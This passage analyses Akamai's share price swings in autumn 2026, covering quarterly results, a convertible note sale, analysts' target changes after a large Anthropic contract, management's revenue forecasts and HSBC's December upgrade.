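Akamai's shares fell by about a third between September 25 and November 4, and as with the fall in June and July, the cause is unclear. They dropped another 9.4% on November 5, the day of the third-quarter results. That drop seems to have come before the results, since Wallace recorded it during trading hours and Akamai normally reports after the market closes.

At $77.84 a share, Akamai was worth $11.2 billion, less than at the start of the year. The equipment for the September contract alone would cost about half that amount, which helps explain why investors cared so much about whether the project would succeed.

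The shares rose 6.7% the next day (Kearing, 2026, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Q4 2026 Earnings Guidance*). Akamai had earned an adjusted $1.77 per share, more than the $1.67 analysts expected. Its fourth-quarter forecast of $1.50 to $1.70 was slightly disappointing because the midpoint was below the expected $1.63. Akamai also said that about $30 million of revenue would be delayed, but investors may have feared worse after such a steep fall.

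Akamai's shares fell 3.4% to $80.29 on Monday, November 9, according to AktienCheck's *Akamai Aktie*. *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade* (Kearing, 2026) linked the fall to the investment bank Baird, which had cut its target price from $140 to $92. Baird kept its neutral rating, so this was not a downgrade.

Akamai's plan to sell another $2.2 billion of convertible notes is a more likely cause. Investors who buy such notes often borrow the company's shares and sell them to limit their losses if the share price falls. This can push the price down on the day of a note sale. Investors traded 16.2 million Akamai shares that day, more than three times the usual number, which fits this explanation.

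### Analysts' target prices

Several analysts raised their price targets after the September contract, but most of those who changed their targets in November cut them. The table shows the changes reported by Kearing, Wallace, Johansen (2026) in *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price Target Lowered at KeyCorp*, and Garza (2026) in *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Has Consensus Target Price of $146.00*.

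| Date | Firm | Rating | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 10 | HSBC | Hold, cut from buy | $171 | $123 |
| September 4 | Citigroup | Neutral | $160 | $122 |
| September 25 | Bank of America | Buy | $175 | $185 |
| September 25 | JPMorgan | Neutral | $158 | $167 |
| September 25 | TD Cowen | Hold | $140 | $149 |
| September 30 | President Capital | Buy | $150 | $168 |
| October 21 | Piper Sandler | Overweight | $158 | $120 |
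| November 2 | Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $165 | $149 |
| November 6 | KeyCorp | Overweight | $195 | $175 |
| November 6 | Scotiabank | Sector outperform | $180 | $120 |
| November 6 | Susquehanna | Positive | $140 | $90 |
| November 9 | Baird | Neutral | $140 | $92 |

"Overweight", "outperform" and "positive" roughly mean "buy". An analyst can keep such a rating while cutting the price target sharply, as Susquehanna did, because the share price has fallen too.

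The three analysts who raised their price targets on September 25 did so by only $9 or $10 each, about 6%. They thought the contract was good for Akamai, but their increases were far smaller than the 22% jump in the share price in late trading. JPMorgan and TD Cowen still did not recommend buying the shares.

Analysts also disagreed about how much Akamai was worth. On November 6, KeyCorp's price target was $175 and Susquehanna's was $90. Analysts often set a target by multiplying expected earnings per share by the price they think investors will pay for each dollar of earnings. The midpoint of Akamai's November forecast for 2026 was about $6.58 per share, which puts KeyCorp's target at nearly 27 times earnings and Susquehanna's at about 14 times. The higher multiple suits a fast-growing company and the lower one a slow-growing company, so the disagreement was probably in large part about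 how fast Akamai would grow.

Analysts' average price target was $137.82 on November 9, about 72% above that day's closing price. This average is not a very useful guide, because it combines new targets with ones they set before the shares fell.

### The arguments for and against

News reports on these changes mostly gave the targets without the analysts' reasons. The optimistic case is that the contracts prove Akamai can sell computing to the most demanding customers. Emarketer's Jacob Bourne said that spending on infrastructure to support AI agents would keep growing, despite concerns about the harm the agents might do. If he is right, Akamai has secured a large customer in a growing market, and other customers may follow.

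Raymond James was the most enthusiastic of the firms that changed their ratings in the autumn. On October 20 it upgraded the shares from "outperform" to "strong buy", with a price target of $170. Piper Sandler cut its price target by $38 the next day.

The main worry about the September contract, raised by Moadel, is that Akamai has to spend $5.5 billion before most of the revenue arrives, so its margins could suffer in the meantime. The Next Web had objected in May that a contract with one customer "concentrates risk as much as it concentrates revenue", and that Akamai's share price would depend on Anthropic continuing to grow for seven years. That objection applies much more strongly to the September contract, which is over six times as large.

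Spending is a stronger reason for worry than Anthropic's warrant. The warrant could increase the number of shares by about 5%, but exercising it would make no sense with the shares at $101.44, below the exercise price of $111.33. Akamai has to buy the servers whatever happens to the share price.

Recent share sales by Akamai's executives are very weak evidence of what they think of the September contract, though some investors might also see them as a warning. Mani Sundaram, an executive vice president, sold almost a third of his shares the day after the company announced the contract, but he did so under a plan he had arranged in advance. All the insiders together sold less than $1.5 million of shares in 90 days.

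### What management told investors in November

According to Lincoln's summary of the November call, management responded to the worry about spending by citing its forecasts of a 13% return and of margins that improve after the first half of 2027. Investors will be able to check the margin forecast within a year, but must wait until the servers are running to check the return.

Akamai's management expects total revenue to exceed $7 billion in 2028 but, according to Wallace, gave no long-term forecasts for the separate business lines. McGowan warned that the new contracts would not bring in their full $2.2 billion in 2028.

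If the contracts bring in $2.1 billion in 2028, the rest of Akamai's revenue has to reach $4.9 billion to meet the forecast, which means growing about 5% a year from 2026. If they bring in only $1.7 billion, the rest has to reach $5.3 billion, or grow about 9% a year. Akamai's total revenue grew 5% in 2025, so the first case is believable, while the second would require a clear improvement in the older businesses or many more cloud customers.

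### HSBC's change of mind

In December, HSBC raised its rating on Akamai from "hold" to "buy" and its price target from $91 to $163, according to 4investors' *Akamai Aktie* (2026). The upgrade was unrelated to Anthropic. HSBC argued that AI models are getting better at hard mathematical problems so quickly that they could threaten existing encryption, and that companies and governments may soon have to spend heavily on security.

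Akamai could benefit from this, since security is its largest business and its servers handle encrypted connections for many websites. But it might have to upgrade those servers without charging much more, and customers could spend most of the money elsewhere. A 79% increase in the target is a lot to base on spending that has not happened yet.

HSBC cut its price target for Akamai from $171 to $123 and then to $91, before raising it to $163, all in about four months. The share price was almost as volatile, and rose 26% between November 9 and December 4, nearly matching its largest one-day gain in 22 years.
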